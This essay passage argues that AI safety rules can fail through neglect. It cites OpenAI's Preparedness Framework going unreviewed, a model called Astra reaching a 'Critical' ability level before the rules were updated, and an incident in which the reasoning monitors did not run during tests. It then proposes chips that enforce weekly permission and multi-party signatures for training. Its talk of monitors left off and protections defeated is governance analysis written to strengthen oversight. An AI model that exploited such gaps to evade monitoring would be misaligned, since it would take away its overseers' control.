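A rule can fail without being repealed if nobody enforces it, sometimes without any decision by the leaders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to review the document at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. The company had planned to update it before any model reached a "Critical" level of ability, but its model Astra reached that level first. OpenAI had paused some of its training and promised new safeguards by then, so it did not ignore the danger, but it was still writing the rules when it already had the model.

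The Hugging Face attack also followed a series of small failures, without anyone having to decide to abandon the safety rules. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with a test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved.

A consortium could set up its chips to stop training when people neglect their duties. The chips would need permission each week to continue a training run, and the founders could refuse to renew it if the run's monitoring was off or its annual review was a month late. Managers might respond by completing the review carelessly, so outside evaluators would have to read it as well as check that it was on time.

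The same chips could protect against an illegal amendment. They would accept new software and limits only after six founders had signed them. If a president declared the old rules void, the chips would still enforce those rules, at least until his engineers defeated the chips' protections.
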